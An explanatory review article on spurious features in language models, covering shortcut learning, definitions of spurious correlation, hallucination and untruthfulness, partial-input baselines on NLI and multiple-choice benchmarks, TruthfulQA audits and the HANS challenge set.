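# Spurious features in language models and their link to untruthful outputs

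## What a spurious feature is and what counts as an untruthful output

A spurious feature is a property of an input that correlates with the right answer in a model's training data but does not make that answer right. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting text, and text is full of such properties. For example, many people whose surname ends in "-ov" come from Russia, so a model trained on a large number of biographies can answer "Russia" when asked where someone called Petrov was born, and usually be right. It will give the same answer for a Petrov born in Toronto, possibly in the same confident tone.

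In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) use surnames of this type (ending in "-kov") to argue that spurious features are a neglected cause of false statements by language models. Their argument makes two claims. The first is that models learn spurious features, which researchers have documented at length on benchmarks, the field's standard tests. The second is that these features cause models to state falsehoods. The second claim needs different evidence because a model can rely on a surface cue in a benchmark without saying anything false about the world, and it can say false things for reasons unrelated to surface cues.

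A feature is any property of the input that a model could use, such as a word, a name or the length of a text. The intended signal is the information that the task's designers want the answer to depend on. For a question about a birthplace, that is a record of where the person was born. A spurious correlation is the statistical association in the data that makes a spurious feature predictive. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, gives the usual statistical account, in which two variables appear related but the relation is a coincidence or comes from some outside variable. With surnames, the outside variable is the family's origin, which influences both a child's surname and likely birthplace.

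The survey takes its title from Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early twentieth century, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to the questioner, whose posture and expression changed when the taps reached the right number. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. In an ordinary performance the questioner's cues and the arithmetic gave the same answer, so Pfungst had to remove the cues to find out which one Hans was using.

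Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In a simple example, they trained a neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures with the same layout very well, but its accuracy fell to chance when the objects were moved, because it had learned to use location instead of shape.

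At least three rules would have fitted the training pictures: classify by shape, classify by location, or count the white pixels (the moons were smaller). Distinguishing these rules requires test data that differ systematically from the training data, which machine learning researchers call out-of-distribution data. A test set drawn at random from the same source is not enough. Geirhos and colleagues use this difference between test sets to classify the rules a network can learn. An overfitting rule works on the training examples but fails on new ones from the same source. A shortcut also works on the new ones and fails only when the source changes. The intended solution still works after that change. They grant that which solution is intended is "in the eye of the beholder", and the star and moon pictures contained nothing from which the network could have learned that its designers cared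 about shape.

### Which correlations are spurious

If whether a feature is spurious depends on intention, we need a way to test for intention. Almost every word in a text correlates with something, and researchers disagree about which of these correlations are spurious.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose the strictest definition in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a task that really requires understanding language, no single feature should carry information about the label (the answer the model has to give). If there are two labels, each should have a probability of exactly 0.5 given any one word, and a word for which the probabilities differ from 0.5 is spurious. For example, if a model has to sort film reviews into positive and negative, most reviews that contain "excellent" are presumably positive, so the word is a spurious feature by this definition.

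A competent reader does not judge a review from the word "excellent" alone, since the review may call the film anything but excellent, or the writer may be sarcastic. The raw correlation between the word and the label mostly reflects how often people use the word in each kind of review. Gardner and colleagues, who use "amazing" as their example, also model how people create such correlations when they write data for a benchmark. If a writer starts from a balanced set of examples and rejects a fraction *r* of the negative ones that contain "excellent" because the combination feels unnatural, the share of positive examples among those left with that word is 1/(2 − *r*). At *r* = 0.5 this is two thirds, however many examples the writer produces. Researchers call a correlation that arises this way an annotation artifact.

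But the proposal depends on the goal. Gardner and colleagues concede that exploiting the word is useful for someone who only wants film reviews sorted accurately. It becomes a fault when the test is supposed to measure understanding.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the standard treats very different kinds of words alike. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive reviews. But it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza and hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually doesn't change the label, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein therefore turns to a causal definition. A label is counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing only that feature would not change the label for any example, and a correlation between the two is then spurious.

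Eisenstein uses a toy grammar to show that the two definitions can disagree in both directions. In the grammar, sentences about pizza are positive with probability (1 + α)/2, where α measures how strongly the writers favour pizza over sushi. At α = 0.8, the word "pizza" predicts praise 90% of the time, although it has no effect on the sentiment. In the other direction, a word can affect the sentiment without predicting it. If half of all positive sentences and half of all negative ones contain a negated verb, as in "wasn't disappointing" and "wasn't delicious", then neither the adjective nor the verb predicts the sentiment by itself. Both pass the test of *Competency Problems*, yet changing either one reverses the sentiment. Such an exact balance would be extremely rare in real text, so nearly every word fails the strict standard. Eisenstein treats the standard as a first filter that finds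 predictive words, and only knowledge of the subject can show whether those words are a threat.

Under the causal definition, "excellent" in a film review is not a spurious feature, because replacing it with "dreadful" usually changes the verdict, and so the label. The director's name can be spurious. If most reviews of Spielberg's films in a model's training data are favourable, and the model leans towards "positive" whenever his name appears, changing the name changes the model's answer but not the reviewer's opinion.

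That still leaves a model that answers "positive" every time it meets "excellent". It relies on a word that matters, and it is nevertheless wrong about "far from excellent". Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, handle this with two quantities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if one replaced the feature with something else that fits the context.
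- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting the feature into an example that lacks both the feature and the label would produce the label.

A director's name scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, while negation scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. Joshi and colleagues take their example of negation from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. "The differential will not grow" contradicts "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time". A reader needs the word "not" to see the contradiction, but the word alone doesn't establish one. They define the spuriousness of a feature as one minus its probability of sufficiency, and they admit that this may be too strict, since context can alter the effect of almost any word. The useful distinction is between features a model should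 ignore altogether, such as a director's name, and features it should read together with the surrounding words, such as "not" and "excellent".

A surname is the same kind of feature as the director's name. If Ms Smith from Leeds marries and becomes Ms Petrova, her birthplace does not change. The causal definition therefore works better for factual questions, and the strict one adds little, because hardly anyone would suppose that a name determines a place of birth.

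Researchers use the term more loosely than any of these definitions. In the first round of their survey, *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) read 65 papers closely and found very few that used a formal causal definition. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed to generalise to new data, was one a human would not use, or was harmful. These grounds can conflict. A person who had never heard of Petrov would also guess Russia from the surname, so using the surname is human-like but irrelevant to the task. Bell and Wang also point out that a spurious correlation can still be useful. The moon's phase drives both the tides and the brightness of the night, so one could predict the tide fairly well from the brightness even though neither affects the other.

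### The surname case in numbers

A simple example shows how often a surname points to the right place and how often it misleads. Suppose 90% of the people with a certain surname come from the place it suggests, and the other 10% come in equal numbers from 200 places, including the suggested one. (The synthetic biographies of Wang and colleagues follow a rule of this form, with adjustable strength.) The suggested place is then right with probability 0.9 + 0.1/200, or 90.05%, and every other place has a probability of 0.05%.

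A language model first meets such facts in pretraining, when it learns to predict the text of a very large corpus. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, selected set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Pretraining minimises a loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the text that came next. If the model ignores the surname and gives all 200 places equal probability, its loss on the birthplace is ln 200, about 5.30. If it uses the surname and assigns the probabilities above, the loss drops to about 0.85, so training favours using the surname. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove a related result for a simpler kind of model, in which spurious correlations can improve performance as long as the test data resemble the training data.

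Suppose a user asks the model about 1,000 people with this surname whose biographies it has never seen. If it names the suggested place each time, about 900 answers are true and about 100 are false. If the 1,000 people instead come from a city where only 30% of those with the surname are immigrants from that place and the rest are locals, the same rule produces about 700 false answers, with no change in the model's confidence.

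It is still reasonable to say of a stranger, "Probably Russia, going by the name." A prior is an estimate made before looking at evidence about the particular case, and 90% is a good prior. But if a model states the guess as a fact, or gives the name more weight than a record it has stored or the user has just supplied, it has taken a shortcut and the surname is a spurious feature.

Memorisation differs from relying on a spurious feature. A model that has memorised the biography of the Petrov from Toronto answers "Toronto" without relying on the surname. Pure memorisation helps only with people in the training data. It would be an overfitting rule in the taxonomy of Geirhos and colleagues, and an ordinary test on new people reveals it. The surname rule scores 90% on the same test, so it can be mistaken for knowledge.

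Repeating an error in the training data is also different from relying on a spurious feature. If a web page wrongly says that the Petrov from Toronto was born in Moscow, a model that repeats the claim has copied a mistake. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls this "garbage in, garbage out". In the surname case, every sentence in the training data can be true, and the model produces a falsehood only when it extends the pattern to the next person.

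Some falsehoods involve no pattern. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A name carries little or no information about a birthday, so the model had no cue to follow. Attributing a false statement to a spurious feature therefore requires ruling out this kind of guessing.

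Calibration is the match between a model's stated or implied confidence and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues borrow the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about nine in ten of the days with a 90% forecast of rain. The surname model is perfectly calibrated if it is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. But if it states its answers without that percentage, about a hundred in every thousand will still be false statements.

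Scoring rules encourage the flat assertion. Kalai and colleagues document that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They propose announcing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. At *t* = 0.5 an error loses one point, and the surname guess still earns 0.80 points on average. At *t* = 0.9 an error loses nine points, and the guess roughly breaks even. Guessing from a cue this strong therefore still gains points unless the penalty is very severe.

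### Untruthful outputs, hallucinations and lies

An untruthful output is a false statement by a model, whether or not the model represents it as false. This definition follows *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark built from common misconceptions, which counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. "I don't know" therefore counts as truthful. A model that declined every question would also count as truthful, so the benchmark scores informativeness separately.

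Honesty is different from truthfulness. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) call a system truthful if what it says is true, and honest if it believes what it says. They prefer to set standards for truthfulness, partly because people can check a statement against the world without deciding what it means for a machine to believe something. According to *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, developers often mistake truthfulness benchmarks for honesty evaluations, but these benchmarks mostly measure accuracy, meaning whether a model's beliefs match the facts.

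A false statement is not necessarily a lie. Evans and colleagues define an AI lie as a falsehood that a selection process favours because it serves the speaker, with hardly any weight given to whether it is true. *The MASK Benchmark* instead defines lying in terms of belief, and compares what a model states under pressure with what it otherwise holds to be true. The surname error is not a lie under either definition if the model has no better evidence than the name. It comes closer to what Evans and colleagues call a negligent falsehood, a statement that a current system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Whether a one-in-ten chance of error is unacceptable presumably depends on how the user plans to use the answer.

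"Hallucination" is the most common term for untruthful output, but its meaning is the least settled. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods, while other writers include departures from the text that the user supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates factuality hallucinations, which contradict the real world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which diverge from the prompt, and criticizes the lack of an agreed scheme in the field. An answer can be factually correct but unfaithful to the prompt. In an example from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), a user gives the model a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. To resolve such cases, the paper defines hallucination as inaccurate world modelling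 that shows up in the output, so the evaluator must specify which world counts.

Most of these uses fit a broad definition of a hallucination as a fluent output that is false, or that neither the input nor the facts support. Under this definition, a birthplace that the surname model states from a name alone counts as a hallucination even if it is true, because the statement lacks support. The model's 900 true answers and 100 false ones come from the same rule, but only the false ones are untruthful outputs.

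An imitative falsehood is a false statement that a model makes because it is common in the training text. One example is the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, which people often write. Lin and colleagues contrast this with a multiplication error. GPT-3, an early large language model, gave 14812 for 1241 × 123 (the answer is 152,643), and nothing in its training text made that particular number likely. Surname errors resemble both cases in part. Probably nobody wrote that the Petrov from Toronto came from Moscow, so the model has no sentence to imitate, but the training data still make the false answer the likely one. Treating every such error as an imitative falsehood would blur the difference between repeating a popular mistake and extending a true generalisation too far.

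### The steps from a cue to a false statement

For a spurious feature to cause an untruthful output, four things have to happen:

1. The cue is in the data: some property of the input predicts the answer without determining it.
2. The model learns the cue.
3. The model uses the cue in place of what it knows or should look for.
4. A false assertion results.

Any step in this chain can fail. A dataset may contain a cue that a given model never picks up. A model may also carry information about a surname's typical origin without using it when a better record is available. Researchers often look for such stored information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the answer depends on it.

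Showing that a model depends on a spurious feature requires an intervention on the input. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two kinds of test that fit the surname case. An invariance test changes something that should not affect the answer. For example, one could replace "Petrov" with "Smith" in a biography that states the birthplace and check whether the model's answer changes. A sensitivity test makes the smallest edit that should change the answer, such as changing the stated birthplace from Moscow to Toronto while keeping the name. A model that changes its answer with the name, or still answers Moscow when the stated birthplace is Toronto, is relying on the surname instead of the stated birthplace.

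Much of the early evidence on spurious features comes from classification, where a model assigns a label such as "contradiction" to a pair of sentences. A wrong label is an error, but it isn't a false statement about the world. Linking a spurious feature to untruthful outputs requires free-standing assertions that someone has checked against the facts, and some reason to think that the feature produced the false ones, rather than guessing or a mistake in the data.

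A cue of this kind also makes false statements hard to detect afterwards. Researchers usually evaluate a detector of false answers by its AUROC, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. Suppose the detector uses the model's confidence, and the model has no information about any of the thousand people beyond the surname. Its confidence is then 90% for both true and false answers, so the detector's AUROC on that group is 0.5.

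## Benchmarks that can be answered without reading the question

The presence of a cue in the data is the easiest to document of the four steps from a cue to a false statement. Pfungst tested Clever Hans by hiding the questioner, which left the horse with only the arithmetic. Researchers who audit a language benchmark usually do the opposite by hiding the part of each item that the answer should depend on, such as the question, and measuring how well a model does with the rest. They call this model a partial-input baseline. If it beats guessing, the remaining text must contain something that predicts the answer.

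### Guessing the label from one sentence

Much of the early work concerned natural language inference, where the model compares two sentences, called the premise and the hypothesis. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs, and its successor MultiNLI. Given each premise, they had to write one hypothesis that was definitely true (entailment), one that was possibly true (neutral) and one that was definitely not true (contradiction). For a photo caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradiction was "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

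In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) deleted the premises from SNLI and MultiNLI and trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses and their labels. The classifier, fastText, treats a sentence as a bag of words and adjacent word pairs. A hypothesis can't follow from or contradict a missing premise, so accuracy should stay near the majority-class rate, the score for always giving the most common label. On SNLI the classifier was right 67.0% of the time, against a majority-class rate of 34.3%. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on the genres it had trained on and 52.3% on new ones, against majority-class rates of 35.4% and 35.2%.

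To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information of each word and label:

log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The association between a word and a label is zero if they are independent, and positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict. "Nobody", "no", "sleeping" and "cat" were associated with contradiction, "outdoors", "animal" and "instrument" with entailment, and "tall", "sad" and "favorite" with neutral. Even the words most strongly associated with a label are fairly rare, so the classifier must have combined many weak clues.

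The writing task explains most of these patterns. A worker who has to produce three sentences quickly needs a method that works for almost any caption. Saying that the people are asleep contradicts nearly every activity, and when a photo showed a dog, as many did, a worker could write about a cat instead. Replacing "dog" with "animal" gives a sentence that must be true. Adding a motive, such as providing for a family, gives one that is plausible but not certain. The instructions may have made this worse, since their example premise was about two dogs running through a field, and the sample answers were "There are animals outdoors" for entailment and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" for neutral.

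The length of a hypothesis was also a clue to its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer, presumably because workers often shortened the premise. In 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses, every word came from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

The fault is in the distribution of the data, as it was with the surnames, and doesn't make any single item wrong. "The man is sleeping" contradicts "The man is juggling", and "sleeping" is not spurious there by the causal definition, because replacing it with "standing" would change the label.

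Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into items their classifier got right without the premise ("easy") and items it got wrong ("hard"), and tested three leading models that were given both sentences. The best model scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The 21-point gap suggests that artifacts inflated the best model's score, although the hard items may also be harder for other reasons. But the model was evidently using the premise too, because a model that used only the classifier's clues would do very badly on the hard items, all of which the classifier got wrong by definition.

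### Ten datasets compared

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, using a neural network instead of a bag of words. The hypotheses came from very different sources. The figures below are for test sets, except those for MultiNLI, which are for its development set.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis alone | Majority class |
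|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | crowd workers, from photo captions | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | crowd workers, from several genres | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | templates about participants in an event | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | answers to school science questions | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | automatically generated inferences | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | premises with one word replaced | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| ADD-1 | premises with an adjective added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% |
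| SICK | rule-based rewrites of existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| DPR | premises with a pronoun filled in | 50.0% | 50.0% |

In six of the ten datasets, the answer could be predicted to some extent from the hypothesis alone. The largest gains over the majority-class rate were on the two datasets for which people had been asked to write the hypotheses, which is consistent with the writing task having introduced the cues. In SNLI, "nobody" appeared only in contradictions.

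In FN+, by contrast, the word replacements often produced ungrammatical sentences, which usually carried the label "not entailed". Poliak and colleagues checked samples of 50 sentences and found that 88% of those the model had correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had correctly labelled as not entailed. Grammar is a clear case of a spurious feature here, because correcting it wouldn't change what follows from the premise.

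The SPR result is harder to classify because some of the dataset's hypotheses can be judged without a premise. Anyone can tell that "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false. The model beat the best published score on this dataset (80.6%) without seeing any premises. Poliak and colleagues regard this as a different kind of bias, which is not strictly wrong as language understanding but doesn't test inference from a text. A high score on partial input can therefore come from knowledge of the world as well as from quirks of the dataset.

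### A near-human score that disappeared

These audits gave models only part of each item. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) also tested BERT, a language model Google had released the year before, on full items. The task was to find the missing assumption in an argument. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The model has to choose between "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", which supports the claim, and "All other search engines redirect to Google", which undermines it.

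BERT's best run scored 77.0%, within three points of people without training in the task (79.8%). Its median over 20 runs was 71.2%. Niven and Kao were suspicious because the task seems to need knowledge about search engines and monopolies that nobody had given the model. They found a clue in the word "not", which appeared in exactly one of the two options in 64% of the items. The option containing it was correct in 61% of those items.

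The word "not" is a weak clue. Choosing the option that contains it and guessing on all other items would give about 57% accuracy over the whole dataset, and on the test items the option with "not" was right only 52% of the time. BERT must have found other clues too, because its best run reached 71.2% when Niven and Kao trained it on the two options alone, with no claim or reason.

They attribute the remaining six points to further clues, because BERT gained four points when they restored the reason and two when they restored the claim. Those gains come from only the best run in each condition. In the median run, restoring either one lowered accuracy, so the calculation doesn't prove much.

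Their final experiment is more convincing. For each test item, they added a copy with the claim negated, so that the other option became correct. Every option was then right once and wrong once, so a model that ignored the claim would score exactly 50%. BERT, trained on the original data and given the full argument, scored 53.3% in its best run and 50.4% on average. Niven and Kao conclude that it had learned nothing about understanding arguments. That seems right for this dataset, which had only 1,210 training items. The experiment also covers the second and third steps from a cue to a false statement, since it shows that the model had learned the cues and was using them in place of the argument. But it does not involve a false statement about the world, because the model only picks one of two sentences.

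### Whether models use what the data allow

Without such an experiment, an audit shows only that a model could succeed by using the cue. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to teaching a person from examples that allow cheating. A student has to cheat to get the answers right if the teacher removes the relevant context, but a student who sees the full context may still learn to do the task properly.

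They tested this on RoBERTa, trained on complete SNLI items. They selected test items that a model could solve from the hypothesis alone or from a bag of words, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis read "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." It is a contradiction if the premise describes a lush green field, and an entailment if the premise describes the Sahara. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would keep its old answer and be wrong. RoBERTa scored about 73% on the 300 edited SNLI items and about 75% on 300 items from a related dataset, while bag-of-words models given the full text scored 16% and 24%.

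The title "Partial-Input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't" is a little too strong for the paper's results. RoBERTa got only 42% of the items right when the label changed from neutral to entailment, and Srikanth and Rudinger attribute a cluster of confident errors to artifacts that overrode the context. Their description of partial-input baselines as "agnostic warning signs" summarizes the results better than the title does.

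Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, ran a broader test on ten datasets. They replaced each premise with one from a random other item, so that the two sentences were unrelated and the correct label became "neutral". They then counted how often a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" changed its answer. On MultiNLI, the models they had trained did so in only 47% to 82% of cases. A model is not using the premise if it still answers "entailment" when the premise is about a barking dog and the hypothesis is about men shuffling around.

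On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, the models changed their answer in 98% to 99% of cases. A partial-input baseline also did very well on this test, so its success did not reliably show how the full models were answering. When the baseline beat always guessing the most common answer by less than ten points, the full models nearly always used the whole item. When the margin was larger, whether they did so depended on the dataset.

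With no examples in its prompt, GPT-3 changed its answer on 93% of the MultiNLI items with a swapped premise. With three sets of examples, this fell to 62%, even though its accuracy on the ordinary test rose. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised some of the benchmark. The examples may also have taught it the artifacts, but the experiment can't separate these explanations. A model that looks only for words shared between the two sentences would also pass the swapped-premise test, because random pairs share few words. Detecting that shortcut requires a purpose-built challenge set such as HANS.

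A dataset can contain spurious features even if partial-input baselines fail on it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates this with a dataset in which each premise and each hypothesis begins with a code word, and only the combination reveals the label. A plus B means entailment, A plus F means contradiction, and A plus D means neutral. A baseline that sees only the premise or only the hypothesis therefore fails, but a model that sees both can label every pair correctly without understanding either sentence.

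They found a natural version of this in SNLI. A model that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the items the first model had failed. In one case the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". The model correctly answered "contradiction". A camera doesn't rule out crying, but people near a camera in the training captions tend to be smiling.

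Audits of newer benchmarks raise the same issue. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines tests in which a model reads the record of an AI agent's failed task and has to find the step where the agent went wrong. In τ-bench, one of the sources of these records, replaying the task confirmed a decisive step for only 11.1% of the failures, and the label for the others is a convention. Where few failures have a real decisive step, the label nearly always marks where the agent gave up, so a rule that always answers "the last step" almost always matches it. On the failures with a confirmed step, rules based on position do little better than chance.

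*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) edits the records to test whether the model uses such a cue, not just whether the cue exists. The edit moves one cue and leaves the error in place, so any change in the model's answer must come from the cue.

### Multiple-choice questions without the question

Current models are mostly tested on multiple-choice exams instead of sentence pairs, so the natural audit is to show them the options without the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) did this with four open models on three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (academic subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text). They put between 5 and 25 solved examples in the prompt instead of training the models on the task. The models beat the majority-class rate in 11 of 12 cases. The largest margin was 33 points, on HellaSwag, where people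 had written the correct endings and a model had written the wrong ones. The difference in style may have been enough to tell them apart.

The models might have memorised the answers, since benchmark questions circulate online. Balepur and colleagues tested this by showing them the question with four blank options, or with the correct answer printed four times, so that only a model that remembered the letter of the right answer could do well. The models beat the majority rate only once, and then only slightly. Judging each option separately also failed to explain the scores on ARC and MMLU, so the models were probably comparing the options. For example, if three of the options are odd numbers and one is even, the even one stands out.

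But comparing options can also involve real reasoning. The researchers asked the models to guess the missing question and then answer it. In 43 cases on ARC, LLaMA-2 guessed a question that one of the options could answer and then picked the right option. In 42% of these cases, its guess had the same meaning as the original question.

Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives some indication of how they answer without the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve such models only the answer options. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. The written reasoning sometimes relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false options, or guessed what the question was. On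 ARC, the guessed question matched the original 83% of the time when the model's answer was right and 9% of the time when it was wrong.

A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so the researchers treat it as weak evidence. Editing the test item gives more reliable evidence. One question asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

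In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) also trained a model to exploit the options, as the early audits did with hypotheses. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on options without questions. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where chance is 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options for MMLU-Pro, which may have a recognisable style. The trained model scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag that other researchers had selected to reduce such problems.

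These numbers measure how far the right options differ from the wrong ones, but an ordinary model may not exploit the difference. Without the fine-tuning, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, which is more than twice the chance rate but only a little over half of the trained version's 41%.

The reverse test is to keep the question and remove the options. *From Small to Large* (2026) did this with three sets of medical exam questions, and the accuracy of twelve models fell by an average of 31.3 percentage points. Not all of the drop can be attributed to spurious features, because recognising the right drug in a list is easier than naming it, even for doctors, and ruling out three wrong diagnoses is a legitimate use of medical knowledge. Still, the drop shows that a multiple-choice score is a poor measure of how often a model would give a patient the right answer in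 its own words.

### TruthfulQA

Most of these benchmarks measure knowledge or reasoning. TruthfulQA is supposed to measure whether a model states falsehoods, so a flaw in it directly affects the evidence on untruthful outputs. A model that repeats popular misconceptions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, will get some of its questions wrong. Lin and colleagues tested models in 2021 and found that the largest were generally the least truthful. They suggested that larger models had learned the misconceptions in their training text more thoroughly. Their finding was about GPT-3 and its contemporaries, and it doesn't show that larger models are less truthful in general.

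TruthfulQA has a version in which models answer in their own words and a multiple-choice version, which is easier to score. Turner and Kurzeja audited the multiple-choice version in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025). According to Chandak and colleagues, each question had four options, and picking the odd one out gave high accuracy without the question. Suppose a question asks what happens if you break a mirror. The wrong options are seven years of bad luck, a curse on the household and a death in the family, and the right one is that you have to sweep up the glass. A model could pick the right answer without seeing the question because it is the only option that isn't a superstition.

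The audit prompted a new version with one right and one wrong option, so neither is the odd one out. The model that Chandak and colleagues trained still scored 83% on it from the options alone, where chance is 50%. They point out that the odd-one-out rule is only one of many ways to separate right options from wrong ones, and that having fewer options may make the task easier.

Part of the 83% may come from knowledge, as with the sentient experts. Many TruthfulQA options are claims about the world, and someone who knows that mirrors don't cause bad luck can reject the superstition without seeing the question. A partial-input baseline doesn't separate such knowledge from a preference for, say, the duller of two sentences. The same ambiguity arises whenever a higher multiple-choice score is taken as evidence that a training method made a model more truthful. If the right options tend to be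 more cautiously worded, a method that makes the model favour cautious wording will raise the score, even if the model gets no better at telling true claims from false ones.

The spurious features in TruthfulQA can therefore make a model look more truthful than it is, but that is no reason to think they cause the model to say false things. The 2021 result for free answers doesn't depend on the answer options, so the audit doesn't affect it. However, that result concerned imitative falsehoods, not models extending a cue to new cases.

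To find out what a model would assert, one has to remove the answer options. Chandak and colleagues propose giving the model only the question and having a second model check whether its answer matches a reference answer. They tested this on mathematics problems whose answers a program could verify, and measured agreement with the program's verdicts using Scott's π, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Matching against the reference reached 0.97 even with a small checking model. Multiple-choice scoring reached 0.26, mostly because it gave credit to models that couldn't produce the answer unaided. On one MMLU-Pro question, DeepSeek-V3 chose the correct option from the list but gave a wrong answer when it saw only the question.

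## Tests of whether models rely on surface cues

Partial-input baselines don't show whether a model relies on a cue when it sees the full item. To test this, researchers build a challenge set, in which the surface cue and the intended signal point to different answers. A model that follows the cue will give a wrong answer that the researchers can predict.

### HANS

The annotation artifacts in SNLI and MultiNLI were mostly properties of the hypothesis alone. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked instead at how the two sentences resemble each other. Their challenge set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), tests for three rules that a model might use to decide that a premise entails a hypothesis:

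- Under the lexical-overlap rule, a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" would then entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- Under the subsequence rule, a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced".
- Under the constituent rule, a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

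All three rules usually give the right answer on ordinary data. In MultiNLI's training set, 2,158 pairs support the lexical-overlap rule and 261 contradict it, so it is right for 89% of the pairs it applies to. The subsequence rule has 1,274 supporting pairs and 72 contradicting ones, and the constituent rule has 1,004 and 58. A model may not learn much from the exceptions to the lexical-overlap rule. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could handle these by learning a second shortcut about negation.

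McCoy and colleagues generated the 30,000 sentence pairs in HANS from 30 templates. The rule gives the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong answer for the rest. The researchers chose the vocabulary so that every noun was a plausible subject or object for the verbs, because otherwise a model could reject "The book read the student" without comparing it to the premise.

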